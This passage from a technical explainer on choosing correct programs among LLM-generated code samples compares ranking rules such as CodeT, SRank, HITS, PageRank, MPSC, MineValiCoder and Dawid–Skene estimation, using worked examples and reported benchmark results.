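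Ranking by the square-root score gives the same order as ranking by the number of solutions times the square of the number of tests. A group that passes half as many tests as another therefore needs more than four times as many solutions to outrank it, compared with more than twice as many under the plain product.

Taking the square root of the number of solutions changes the result for a HumanEval problem about removing vowels from a string. The 31 correct solutions passed 170 tests, and 41 solutions that failed to remove upper-case vowels passed 147. Multiplying the number of solutions by the number of tests gives 5,270 for the correct group and 6,027 for the wrong one. With the square root, the correct group scores slightly higher, at about 947 to 941.

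The square root matched or beat the plain product across the models and benchmarks the researchers tried. It still gave too much weight to the number of solutions in a problem about strings of prime length, where 20 programs treated 1 as a prime and passed 205 tests. The 9 programs that handled 1 correctly passed 222. CodeT chose one of the 20, whereas ranking by pass count would have put the 9 first.

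### SRank: credit for partial agreement

*Functional Overlap Reranking for Neural Code Generation* (To, Nguyen and Bui, 2023) raises two objections to CodeT. First, solutions with the same pass pattern don't always behave alike. One program may fail t2 by returning 5 and another by returning 0, yet CodeT can put them in the same group. Second, CodeT gives a group no credit for being similar to another group.

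Their method, SRank, therefore groups solutions by their outputs and measures how much the groups overlap:

1. Run every solution on every test input and cluster the solutions with identical outputs.
2. For each pair of clusters, compute the share of inputs on which their outputs match, as DS3 does for pairs of solutions. These shares form a matrix *I*, with ones on its diagonal.
3. Give each cluster a value based on its size, the number of tests it passes, or both. These values form a vector *V*.
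4. Compute the scores *R* = *IV*, so that each cluster receives its own value plus a share of every other cluster's value in proportion to their overlap.

In the example, the overlaps equal the DS3 edge weights given earlier. If *V* is the size multiplied by the number of tests passed, as in CodeT, the scores for the clusters of A, C and E, in that order, are:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1/4 & 3/4 \\ 1/4 & 1 & 0 \\ 3/4 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 6 \\ 4 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8.5 \\ 5.5 \\ 6.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

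A and B still come first, but E now ranks above C and D because it overlaps so much with the leading cluster.

If *V* contains only the cluster sizes, the scores are 3.25, 2.5 and 2.5. Each score is one program's total agreement with all the samples, including itself. As long as no program crashes, SRank then gives the same order as soft MBR-exec, so it mainly adds the evidence from the expected outputs to that method.

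Partial credit is useful when wrong programs are mostly near misses, such as a correct algorithm that fails on an empty list. It can make the ranking worse when several programs are based on the same misreading of the task but have different smaller bugs. Exact clustering would put these programs in separate clusters, while SRank raises their scores because their outputs partly agree.

### Which errors each rule tolerates

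Two changes to the example show a weakness in each rule. The first adds two more solutions identical to C. The second keeps the original five solutions and adds two more tests like t4. Each of these tests has two distinct input values, repeats the larger one and wrongly lists it as the expected output. Each cell gives the score of A and B, then the score of C and D. E never ranks first.

| Rule | Original example | Two more solutions like C | Two more tests like t4 |
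|---|---|---|---|
| Pass count | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Cluster size (AlphaCode, MBR-exec) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Agreement with other solutions (soft MBR-exec) | 2.25 and 1.5 | 2.75 and 3.5 | 2.17 and 1.33 |
| CodeT, plain product | 6 and 4 | 6 and 8 | 6 and 8 |
| CodeT, square root | 4.2 and 2.8 | 4.2 and 4 | 4.2 and 5.7 |
| SRank, with size × tests | 8.5 and 5.5 | 9.5 and 9.5 | 9 and 9 |

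The pass count depends on reliable tests. Repeated errors in the tests can distort it, but a wrong solution does not score higher for being common. Cluster size and soft MBR-exec depend on correct solutions agreeing more than wrong ones do. Wrong expected outputs do not affect them, but they fail when one mistake is more common than the right program, whether by accident or because someone has added copies.

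CodeT works only if the two kinds of evidence, taken together, favour the correct group. It can tolerate moderate noise in one if the other is good, and the square root makes it more tolerant of common wrong solutions. SRank does slightly better here than the plain product, which picks the wrong group where SRank ties, but only because E happens to be nearly correct in a way that helps the correct group.

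To et al. tested the assumption that wrong solutions rarely agree. They took pairs of HumanEval solutions with identical outputs and estimated how often both were wrong. The estimates ranged from 17% to 37% across six models and averaged 26%. They consider this strong support for the assumption. Agreement was usually a good sign, but about one agreeing pair in four was still wrong, and the share is probably higher on hard problems, where few correct solutions exist to agree with each other.

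### The original experiments

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested CodeT in 2022 on five models that are now long out of date. The table gives pass@1 for a single greedy answer and then for CodeT:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% → 44.5% | 45.9% → 55.4% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 61.9% |
| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% → 65.8% | 58.1% → 67.7% |
| InCoder | 16.4% → 20.6% | 21.3% → 34.4% |
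| CodeGen | 29.7% → 36.7% | 42.4% → 49.5% |

The comparison with the greedy baseline understates the selector's contribution, because CodeT chose from samples drawn at a high temperature, which are worse on average. To and colleagues reused the code-davinci-002 samples and found that a random pick was correct for 37.1% of HumanEval problems, so CodeT gained almost 29 points over random selection from the same samples.

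The gains were smaller on harder problems. With code-davinci-002, CodeT raised pass@1 on APPS from 27.2% to 34.6% for introductory problems, from 5.1% to 8.1% for interview problems and from 1.8% to 2.2% for competition problems. On CodeContests, pass@1 rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model one worked example per problem and discarded every solution that failed it. On CodeContests, this filter alone reached 9.9%, compared with 2.1% for CodeT alone, and adding CodeT to the filter lowered the result to 9.6%. The researchers attribute the drop to poor generated tests.

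With code-cushman-001, a correct solution was available but not chosen on 53 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The researchers attribute about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, missed corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the task.

To et al. compared SRank with CodeT on six models, including StarCoder and two versions of WizardCoder. On HumanEval, SRank's pass@1 was higher for all six, by an average of 3.6 points. CodeGen had the largest gain, from 36.7% to 43.1%, while code-davinci-002 rose from 65.8% to 69.7%. On MBPP, the average gain was only 1.2 points. On APPS, code-davinci-002 gained 3.2 points on introductory problems and just over 1 point on each of the harder levels.

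Overlap doesn't account for all of this, because SRank also forms its clusters differently. Removing the overlap matrix while keeping SRank's clusters, sizes and test results lowered pass@1 by an average of 2.2 points on HumanEval and 0.3 points on MBPP. Two of the six models did slightly better on MBPP without it. The evidence for partial credit is therefore fairly good on HumanEval and weak on MBPP. Comparing all these rules also requires running them on the same pass matrices, as later studies have done.

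The benefit nearly disappeared when To and colleagues tried Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, on HumanEval. A random sample was correct for 78.0% of problems, compared with 77.4% for CodeT and 79.2% for SRank. SRank's lead over random choice is about two problems out of 164. The model's samples were very similar, even at a temperature of 0.8, so choosing among them made little difference. To and colleagues suggest sampling with more randomness to get more varied candidates.

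Researchers were still comparing selectors on HumanEval in 2026. The large gains of 2022 and 2023 show that these scores can pick out correct programs from a varied, mediocre pool, but those gains are a poor guide to how much a current model would improve on the same problems.

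## Scoring by centrality that spreads through the graph

The pass count gives every test the same weight, even though some tests are more trustworthy than others. Without labels, the only evidence about a test is which solutions pass it. This suggests scoring a test highly if good solutions pass it, and a solution highly if it passes good tests. The two sets of scores depend on each other, as in HITS, so the calculation Kleinberg designed for web pages also works on a pass matrix, with solutions as hubs and tests as authorities.

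### HITS on the pass matrix

The procedure is:

1. Give every solution a score of 1.
2. Set each test's score to the sum of the scores of the solutions that pass it.
3. Set each solution's score to the sum of the scores of the tests it passes.
4. Divide the solution scores by the largest one, then repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

If *M* is the pass matrix, *x* the list of solution scores and *z* the list of test scores, steps 2 and 3 are

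$$z = M^\top x, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = Mz = MM^\top x$$

The entry of *MM*<sup>⊤</sup> in row *i* and column *j* is the number of tests that solutions *i* and *j* both pass. For the example, with the solutions in the order A to E, it is

$$MM^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 3&3&1&1&2\\ 3&3&1&1&2\\ 1&1&2&2&0\\ 1&1&2&2&0\\ 2&2&0&0&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first round gives A and B a score of 10 and the others 6, which is the weighted count from the opening example. Further rounds separate E from C and D:

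| Round | A and B | E | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Once the scores converge, another round multiplies them all by the same number. A's new score, for example, is 3 + 3 + 0.47 + 0.47 + 2 × 0.64, or about 8.23, and dividing by 8.23 brings it back to 1. The scores are therefore an eigenvector of *MM*<sup>⊤</sup>, a vector that the matrix only rescales, with an eigenvalue of about 8.23.

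To see why the scores settle there, note that *MM*<sup>⊤</sup> is symmetric, so any starting scores *x*<sub>0</sub> are a sum of perpendicular eigenvectors *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, with coefficients *c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub> and so on. If λ<sub>1</sub> is the largest eigenvalue, then after *k* rounds, ignoring the rescaling, the scores are

$$(MM^\top)^k x_0 = \lambda_1^k\left(c_1v_1 + \sum_{i\ge 2} c_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1}\right)^k v_i\right)$$

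If λ<sub>1</sub> is strictly the largest, every ratio in the sum is below 1, so repeated rounds shrink every term except the *v*<sub>1</sub> term toward zero. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics add that the starting scores must not be perpendicular to the leading eigenvector. Setting every starting score to 1 guarantees this, because a matrix without negative entries has a leading eigenvector without negative entries. In the example, the second-largest eigenvalue is about 3.49, so each round shrinks the remaining error to roughly 42% of its previous size.

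E ranks above C because of which other solutions pass its tests. A and B pass both t2 and t3, while only C and D pass t4. The higher rank doesn't make E a better program, since C is right whenever the largest value occurs only once. HITS scores are not probabilities of being correct, although under some models of random error a leading eigenvector can estimate how reliable each test is.

Wang and colleagues use this kind of scoring in GenX when no trusted solution is available. They interpret a solution's score as roughly the proportion of tests it passes, if all the tests are correct. This interpretation is exact in the example without t4, where the three remaining tests get equal scores and the solutions get 1 (A and B), 2/3 (E) and 1/3 (C and D). The match is partly a coincidence, because with one more copy of C in the pool, t1 would score higher than t2 and t3, although all three are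 correct.

### Groups that share no tests

HITS is closely related to CodeT's plain product of the number of solutions and the number of tests. Suppose the solutions fall into groups, where all solutions in a group pass the same tests and no test belongs to two groups. A group of *a* solutions and *b* tests has the eigenvalue *a* × *b*, which is its CodeT score. If three solutions pass the same four tests, their scores grow by a factor of 12 in every round, while the scores of five solutions that pass two other tests grow by a factor of 10. After 20 rounds, the scores in the second group are below 3% of those in the first, and this ratio continues towards zero.

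HITS therefore picks the same winner as CodeT here but gives no useful order for the rest. *Respect My Authority! HITS Without Hyperlinks, Utilizing Cluster-Based Language Models* (2008) ranks documents by their links to clusters of similar documents. It also calls HITS ill-suited to links based on membership in disjoint clusters. One remedy is to add a constant to every score in each round so that no group's scores fall to zero. *Ranking in evolving complex networks* (2017) mentions a HITS variant that does this.

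When groups share some tests, HITS can differ from CodeT. The two altered versions of the example show this:

| Version | A and B | C and D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Two more solutions like C | 1 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Two more tests like t4 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.42 |

With two more solutions like C, CodeT's plain product ranks the wrong group first, but HITS still puts A and B first. A and B score higher under HITS because they share t1 with the C group and t2 and t3 with E. A fifth solution like C would reverse the order. With two more tests like t4, HITS fails, as do the pass count and CodeT.

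### Why the easiest test ranks first

The iteration also ranks the tests. With scores scaled so that the highest is 1, t1 gets 1, t2 and t3 get 0.90, and t4 gets 0.32. The wrong test, t4, comes last, as it should, but t1 comes first because it is easy. Four of the five solutions pass it, including two wrong ones, while t2 and t3 better distinguish A from C.

A test's score is a sum over the solutions that pass it, so a test that every solution passes always gets the highest possible score. Such a test adds the same amount to each solution's score, which makes the scores more alike. Adding one to the example would raise E's score from 0.64 to 0.74 and C's from 0.47 to 0.68. For this reason, it helps to remove these tests before running HITS.

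Another remedy is to let failures count against a test. *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes a system that writes scientific code and tests in a loop. It bases a test's score on the average score of the solutions that pass the test minus the average score of those that fail it. A solution's score is the share of the previous round's total test score that comes from the tests it passes. In the example, if each solution's starting score is the share of tests it passes (0.75 for A and B, 0.5 for the others), the difference is 0.167 for t2 and t3, 0.125 for t1 and −0.167 for t4. The easiest test no longer ranks first, and the wrong test counts against the solutions that pass it.

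### PageRank: dividing each vote

In HITS, a test contributes its full score to every solution that passes it. In PageRank, each vertex divides its score equally among its edges. *BiRank* (2017), which concerns ranking on two-sided graphs in general, draws the same contrast, noting that PageRank-style methods normalise the edge weights, while HITS-style methods normalise the scores after each round.

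PageRank also has a restart. One can picture somebody walking along the edges of the graph at random who occasionally jumps to a randomly chosen vertex. If the walker follows an edge with probability α and jumps with probability 1 − α, the score of vertex *i* is

$$r_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{N} + \alpha\sum_{j \text{ joined to } i} \frac{r_j}{d_j}$$

where *N* is the number of vertices and *d<sub>j</sub>* is the number of edges at vertex *j*.

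Without the restart, PageRank would score each vertex by its pass count, which is its number of edges. If each vertex starts with that score, it sends 1 along each edge and receives 1 along each edge, so its score stays the same. This holds because agreement edges have no direction, whereas web links do, so PageRank on the web is more than a count of links.

With α = 0.85, a common choice, PageRank gives A and B a score of 1, C and D 0.76, and E 0.71, again scaled so that the top score is 1. C and D rank above E, the reverse of the HITS order, because t4 divides its score between only two solutions, while t2 and t3 each divide theirs among three. The restart also keeps t4's score from falling too low. Dividing votes therefore weakens the effect of easy tests but increases the reward for passing a test that few solutions pass. This larger reward is useful if the test is hard and correct, but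 harmful if its expected output is wrong.

### MPSC: smooth scores and a prior

Huang and colleagues score the three-part graph of MPSC with a method related to PageRank. Each vertex *i* gets a score *f<sub>i</sub>* that balances two aims. Vertices joined by a strong edge should have similar scores, on the assumption that outputs that agree are either both correct or both wrong. Each score should also stay close to a prior *y<sub>i</sub>*, an initial estimate of how good the output is.

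For the first aim, MPSC penalises differences across edges. If *W<sub>ij</sub>* is the weight of the edge between *i* and *j*, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is now the total weight of the edges at *i*, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(f_i-f_j)^2 = \sum_i d_i f_i^2 - \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}f_if_j = f^\top(D-W)f$$

Here *D* is a matrix with the values *d<sub>i</sub>* on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and *D* − *W* is called the graph Laplacian. This penalty alone can't rank anything, because it is zero when all scores are equal.

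In their experiments, Huang and colleagues use a normalised version that compares *f<sub>i</sub>*/√*d<sub>i</sub>* with *f<sub>j</sub>*/√*d<sub>j</sub>* instead. If the graph is connected, this penalty is zero when every score is proportional to √*d<sub>i</sub>*, so it already favours well-connected vertices. With *T* = *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>*WD*<sup>−1/2</sup>, the full problem is to minimise

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\, f^\top(I-T)f + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\lVert f-y\rVert^2$$

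The published objective lacks the first ½, which only changes the effective value of α. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha(I-T)f + (1-\alpha)(f-y) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad f = \alpha Tf + (1-\alpha)y$$

MPSC starts with *f* = *y* and applies the last equation repeatedly. The eigenvalues of *T* lie between −1 and 1, so each round multiplies the error by at most α. Convergence usually takes about 50 rounds and less than 0.1 seconds. The iteration comes from *Ranking on Data Manifolds*, by Zhou, Weston and colleagues, who designed it to rank data such as text and images.

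The link with PageRank appears when we multiply each score by √*d<sub>i</sub>*. The new scores *r* = *D*<sup>1/2</sup>*f* satisfy

$$r = \alpha WD^{-1}r + (1-\alpha)D^{1/2}y$$

The matrix *WD*<sup>−1</sup> divides each vertex's vote among its edges, and the last term is the restart. So an MPSC score is a PageRank score divided by √*d<sub>i</sub>*, with a restart that favours vertices with a high prior.

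The value of α controls how far the prior spreads. Writing out the iteration in full gives

$$f = (1-\alpha)\left(y + \alpha Ty + \alpha^2T^2y + \cdots\right)$$

where the term with *T*<sup>*k*</sup> carries the prior along paths of *k* edges. Huang and colleagues set α to 0.95 on most graphs but to 0.01 when the average edge weight is below 0.16. At 0.01, the scores are almost entirely the prior, and the edges do little more than break ties.

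### MPSC's results with different priors

Huang and colleagues tried four priors:

- *Uniform* gives every vertex the same value.
- *Lexical* measures how much an output's text resembles the other outputs of its kind, using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences.
- *Semantic* groups outputs that have identical edges to the outputs of the other kinds. A solution's prior is proportional to the size of its group times the number of tests and the number of specifications it agrees with.
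- *Label* gives weight only to the example tests in the problem description, of which there are two on average. These are trusted tests, so this version isn't label-free.

The table gives pass@1 in percent for solutions from GPT-3.5-Turbo. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more held-out tests.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo alone | 68.38 | 58.75 | 66.80 | 2.57 |
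| CodeT | 78.05 | 67.87 | 71.90 | 9.92 |
| MPSC, uniform | 74.17 | 65.05 | 69.34 | 4.71 |
| MPSC, lexical | 82.32 | 74.39 | 68.38 | 5.45 |
| MPSC, semantic | 83.38 | 73.54 | 73.23 | 10.09 |
| MPSC, label | 84.29 | 73.47 | – | 11.94 |

MPSC with the uniform prior, where any gain must come from the edges, scored 5.8 points higher on HumanEval than GPT-3.5-Turbo alone. The semantic prior added another 9.2 points. With the uniform prior, MPSC did worse than CodeT on all four benchmarks. Sun and colleagues later reached 80.49% on a related pool with plain pass counts, so spreading scores from a uniform prior is hard to recommend.

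Spreading scores through the graph does so little partly because, on a well-connected graph with α = 0.95, the scores stay close to √*d<sub>i</sub>*, so the ranking is nearly a count of edges. In the example, with the earlier second-largest-value specification included, the uniform version gives A and B a score of 1, E 0.84, and C and D 0.78. Using √*d<sub>i</sub>* alone gives 1, 0.83 and 0.75.

The second reason applies when the graph consists of separate groups. Suppose four solutions all pass the same four tests and have no other edges. With a uniform prior, each keeps a score equal to its prior. A lone solution that passes four tests of its own scores 1.49 times as high, because it receives the whole vote of each test instead of a quarter. CodeT and HITS do the opposite, and this result goes against the assumption that agreement among solutions is a good sign. The semantic prior corrects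 it by starting the larger group at 4 × 4 = 16 and the lone solution at 4 × 1 = 4.

MPSC's semantic prior extends CodeT's plain product to specifications, so some of MPSC's success comes from CodeT's idea. Without specifications, the prior is exactly the number of solutions times the number of tests, so comparing this version of MPSC with CodeT helps show the effect of spreading the scores. This version reached 82.32% on HumanEval, 4.3 points above CodeT, but was 1.7 points below CodeT on MBPP and 0.8 points below on CodeContests. The comparison is imperfect because CodeT had 500 tests per problem and MPSC only 100, but the results suggest that spreading the scores helped on HumanEval and did little or nothing on the other two.

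Ranking the solutions by the semantic prior alone, with α set to zero, would answer the question directly, but Huang and colleagues don't report that experiment. They may have come close to it unintentionally on CodeContests, because solutions to hard problems pass few tests and the graphs are probably sparse enough for α to be 0.01.

The prior had an even larger effect when it included tests known to be correct. When Huang and colleagues added one test verified against a trusted solution to the uniform version, HumanEval pass@1 rose from 74.17% to 85.37%. Ten such tests raised it to 89.02%. On MBPP, one test raised pass@1 by only half a point, and ten raised it by 2.4 points.

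### MPSC on other models, and its choice of tests

MPSC with the semantic prior also helped other models. On HumanEval, it raised GPT-4 from 81.48% to 92.15% and Code Llama-34B from 51.78% to 70.97%. Across six versions of Code Llama and WizardCoder, it beat CodeT by 0.7 to 6.9 points. Some of these leads are too small to mean much, because MPSC's results varied by about 1 to 2 points when the researchers repeated the sampling with three random seeds for the WizardCoder models.

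The method still worked with fewer tests and specifications. With GPT-3.5-Turbo on HumanEval, it scored 78.93% with ten of each and 83.38% with 100 tests and 50 specifications. The uniform version did better on problems whose graphs had more edge weight. The researchers present this as evidence that the method depends on dense graphs, but easy problems would produce the same pattern, because more of their solutions and tests are correct and therefore agree.

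MPSC's pass@5 on HumanEval was 84.45%, barely above its pass@1, because solutions with identical edges and priors get identical scores and fill the top places together. Taking one solution from each such group in turn raised pass@5 to 89.75%. This is also worth doing with any other method that scores behaviour, if the user can be shown several suggestions.

MPSC also ranks tests. On HumanEval, the top-ranked test was correct for 96.95% of problems, whereas 63.83% of all generated tests were correct. This is good evidence that agreement can identify correct tests on HumanEval, but a correct test can still be so easy that it doesn't separate the candidates. On MBPP, the figures were 55.72% and 34.64%, so even the top-ranked test was wrong for more than two problems in five.

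### MineValiCoder: mutual validation after repair

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MineValiCoder*, return to a HITS-like score but use it on a small pool of solutions that a model has already repaired. The system works as follows:

1. A model writes eight test suites from the problem description.
2. For each test, the model sees only the description and the input and predicts the output again. The system keeps the test if this prediction matches the original expected output.
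3. For each suite, a model writes a solution and tries to repair it whenever it fails a test. The system accepts a new version only if it passes the test being repaired and every test in the suite that the previous version passed.
4. The system pools the tests from all the suites, runs the eight solutions on them and scores both sides.
5. It removes solutions with an inconsistent pattern of passes and returns the highest-scoring solution that remains.

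Checking the predicted outputs raised the share of valid tests from 80.65% to 93.34% on HumanEval and from 72.87% to 84.11% on APPS. The check is a vote by one model, so it can't catch a misreading that the model repeats. Qwen3-4B wrote the tests for all the main experiments, so when GPT-4 wrote the solutions, the tests at least came from a different model.

The scoring step updates both sides at once:

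$$x_k = (1-\beta)x_{k-1} + \beta Mz_{k-1}, \qquad z_k = (1-\beta)z_{k-1} + \beta M^\top x_{k-1}$$

It then rescales the scores to sum to 1, and stops when they change by less than 10<sup>−5</sup> or after 30 rounds. Zhao and colleagues call β a damping factor, the usual name for α in PageRank, but here β only controls how each new score is mixed with the old one. This changes the speed of convergence but not the result. Unlike PageRank, the rule doesn't divide votes by the number of edges and has no restart. For any β strictly between 0 and 1, the scores approach those of HITS.

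Zhao and colleagues' formula gives more weight to easy tests that all solutions pass, because such tests receive every solution's score. They claim that it gives these tests less weight.

The filter in step 5 removes a solution if it fails a test that scores higher than one it passes. Each surviving solution therefore passes the top-ranked tests down to some point and fails all those below it. In the original example, this gives the correct result. A and B fail only t4, the lowest-scoring test, so they stay. C and D fail t2 and t3 but pass t4, and E fails t1 but passes t2, so the filter removes all three.

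With two more solutions like C, the filter turns a correct choice into a wrong one. HITS still ranks A and B first, but t4 now scores higher than t2 and t3 because four solutions pass it. A and B fail t4 and pass t2, so the filter removes them, and only the solutions with C's mistake remain. The filter is therefore less tolerant of a common error than the HITS scores it uses.

### What MineValiCoder's ablations show

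In the published experiments, the filter helped anyway. With GPT-4, it raised pass@1 from 92.10% to 96.34% on HumanEval, from 59.33% to 64.00% on APPS, and from 47.33% to 51.33% on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems. On MBPP, the gain was only 0.4 points.

Zhao and colleagues also switched the three main parts of the system on and off for GPT-4 on HumanEval. "Mutual validation" means the scores and the filter together.

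| Checking tests | Repair | Mutual validation | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 80.10% |
| no | yes | no | 87.80% |
| no | no | yes | 89.63% |
| no | yes | yes | 90.85% |
| yes | yes | no | 92.68% |
| yes | no | yes | 93.90% |
| yes | yes | yes | 96.34% |

Adding mutual validation to the other two parts raised pass@1 from 92.68% to 96.34%, or six more problems out of 164. But the complete system without the filter reached 92.10%, about one problem fewer than the version without mutual validation. On these figures, once the system had checked the tests and repaired the solutions, the centrality scores helped only by ranking the tests for the filter.

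Counting the solutions that pass each test could also produce such a ranking. Zhao and colleagues don't test this or compare pass counts, CodeT and HITS on the same repaired solutions. The 9.5-point gain from mutual validation alone is more impressive, but the baseline takes a single solution while mutual validation chooses from eight, so a simpler selector might have gained as much.

Repair also makes some edges weaker evidence. The system has revised each solution to pass the tests in one suite, so the solution agrees with that suite partly because of the revision. Tests from the other seven suites give more independent evidence about the solution, but the scoring treats all passes alike.

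The complete MineValiCoder system did better than CodeT with all four models. Each cell lists pass@1 percentages for a direct answer, CodeT and MineValiCoder, in that order. APPS and LiveCodeBench each had 150 problems.

| Model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.10, 92.07, 96.34 | 38.67, 41.33, 51.33 | 30.67, 45.33, 64.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 87.80, 90.85, 93.29 | 16.67, 19.33, 26.67 | 4.00, 10.00, 19.33 |
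| Qwen3-4B | 76.22, 82.31, 92.07 | 21.33, 22.00, 28.67 | 14.00, 23.33, 27.33 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63.41, 74.39, 84.76 | 8.67, 10.67, 18.00 | 3.33, 4.00, 8.67 |

The gains on the contest problems are large, but some may come from repair rather than better selection. Unlike CodeT, which only selects among solutions, MineValiCoder also rewrites them, so it can produce a correct program even when none of the original samples was correct. The ablation of the three parts covers only HumanEval, where GPT-4 already scored near the maximum, so it can't show how much of the gain on APPS or LiveCodeBench came from selection.

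## Scoring by estimating how reliable each test is

HITS gives high scores to easy tests as well as good ones. A statistical approach separates a test's easiness from its quality. It treats each test as an annotator that labels every solution "correct" (a pass) or "incorrect" (a failure) and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. The true labels are also unknown, so the method estimates both the labels and the error rates from the pass matrix.

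### Dawid and Skene: error rates without the truth

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this approach for patient records, where observers can make errors and nobody knows the true answer. Applied to a pass matrix, their model has two numbers for each test *j*:

- α<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that a correct solution passes it.
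- β<sub>*j*</sub> is the probability that an incorrect solution passes it.

The difference δ<sub>*j*</sub> = α<sub>*j*</sub> − β<sub>*j*</sub> is the test's discriminative power. In the example, both correct solutions and two of the three incorrect ones pass t1, so its discriminative power is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. It is 2/3 for t2 and t3, and −2/3 for the misleading test t4.

The model assumes conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a solution is correct, its result on one test doesn't help us predict its result on another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) says the model simplifies reality but has been widely used to combine the answers of paid online annotators.

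Dawid and Skene fit the model with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Give each solution *i* a starting probability *r<sub>i</sub>* of being correct, such as the share of tests it passes.
2. Set π, the overall share of correct solutions, to the average of the *r<sub>i</sub>*. Estimate α<sub>*j*</sub> as the pass rate on test *j* with each solution weighted by *r<sub>i</sub>*, and β<sub>*j*</sub> as the pass rate with weights 1 − *r<sub>i</sub>*.
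3. Update each solution's probability with Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{r_i}{1-r_i} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\prod_{j\text{ passed}}\frac{\alpha_j}{\beta_j}\prod_{j\text{ failed}}\frac{1-\alpha_j}{1-\beta_j}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

On the example, this gives:

| Round | A and B | C and D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
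| Limit | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The method correctly rejects C and D but accepts E. After the first round, its estimates for t1 are α = 0.76 and β = 0.85, so passing this valid test counts against a solution.

The independence assumption causes this. C and D share a mistake, so among the incorrect solutions, the ones that fail t2 also fail t3 and pass t1 and t4. Under the assumption, only the hidden label can account for such a pattern, and the split that fits it best is A, B and E against C and D. A better optimiser would not help, because the final labelling reproduces exactly how often each row occurs in the table, and no other labelling can fit better than that.

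*ExeCRE* (2026) swaps the roles and treats the programs as the annotators. It gives each test input a hidden label and each program an error rate, and fits both to a table recording whether the programs' outputs are consistent. The paper argues that the original Dawid–Skene model estimates error rates poorly in this setting, so it uses a modified version. If no program's estimated reliability reaches a threshold, the system uses a fallback instead of selecting a program.

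### Reading reliability from covariances

EM can also get stuck at a local optimum. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) gives a way to rank the annotators without starting from a guess at the labels. The method uses the covariance of two tests, which is the share of solutions that pass both minus the product of the tests' pass rates.

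Under conditional independence, the share of solutions that pass both tests *j* and *k* is πα<sub>*j*</sub>α<sub>*k*</sub> + (1 − π)β<sub>*j*</sub>β<sub>*k*</sub>. The pass rate of test *j* is *p<sub>j</sub>* = πα<sub>*j*</sub> + (1 − π)β<sub>*j*</sub>. Subtracting *p<sub>j</sub>p<sub>k</sub>* and simplifying leaves

$$\operatorname{Cov}(j,k) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_j\,\delta_k$$

Each covariance between two different tests is therefore the product of their discriminative powers times a constant. A matrix whose entries are all products of this kind has rank one, and its leading eigenvector is proportional to the list of δ<sub>*j*</sub>. Parisi and colleagues state the result in terms of balanced accuracy, the average of an annotator's accuracy on positive and negative items. Discriminative power is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so both measures give the same order.

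The diagonal entries are the tests' variances, *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*), and don't fit the pattern, so they have to be replaced with values estimated from the other entries. With three tests, for example, Cov(1,2) × Cov(1,3) / Cov(2,3) gives the replacement entry for test 1.

The eigenvector gives only relative reliabilities, but *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026), which applies a later version of the method to particle physics, notes that the balanced accuracies can be calculated if the share of positive items is known. The eigenvector also does not determine the overall sign, because reversing the sign of every δ<sub>*j*</sub> leaves all the products unchanged. Parisi and colleagues suggest choosing the sign by assuming that most annotators are better than random.

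In a simulation with 100 annotators and 600 items, where some annotators were worse than random, the most accurate annotator had the largest entry in the eigenvector in at least 80% of runs. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, which here are the solutions. Sampling more tests adds annotators, but measuring each covariance accurately requires more solutions.

The researchers also trained 33 machine-learning algorithms on each of 17 real datasets. Starting EM from the eigenvector's weighted vote worked at least as well as starting it from a majority vote. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) turns this combination into a two-stage algorithm and proves that it reaches the best possible accuracy when the model's assumptions hold.

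They don't hold in the example. The covariances are:

| | t2 | t3 | t4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| t2 | | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| t3 | | | −0.24 |

These six numbers fit the rank-one pattern perfectly, with reliabilities for t1 to t4 in the ratio −1/3 : 1 : 1 : −1. The true ratio is 1/2 : 1 : 1 : −1, so t1 again gets the wrong sign. A good rank-one fit therefore doesn't prove that the errors are independent. The rule for choosing the overall sign doesn't help either, because two tests come out positive and two negative.

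### Why centring removes the credit for easy tests

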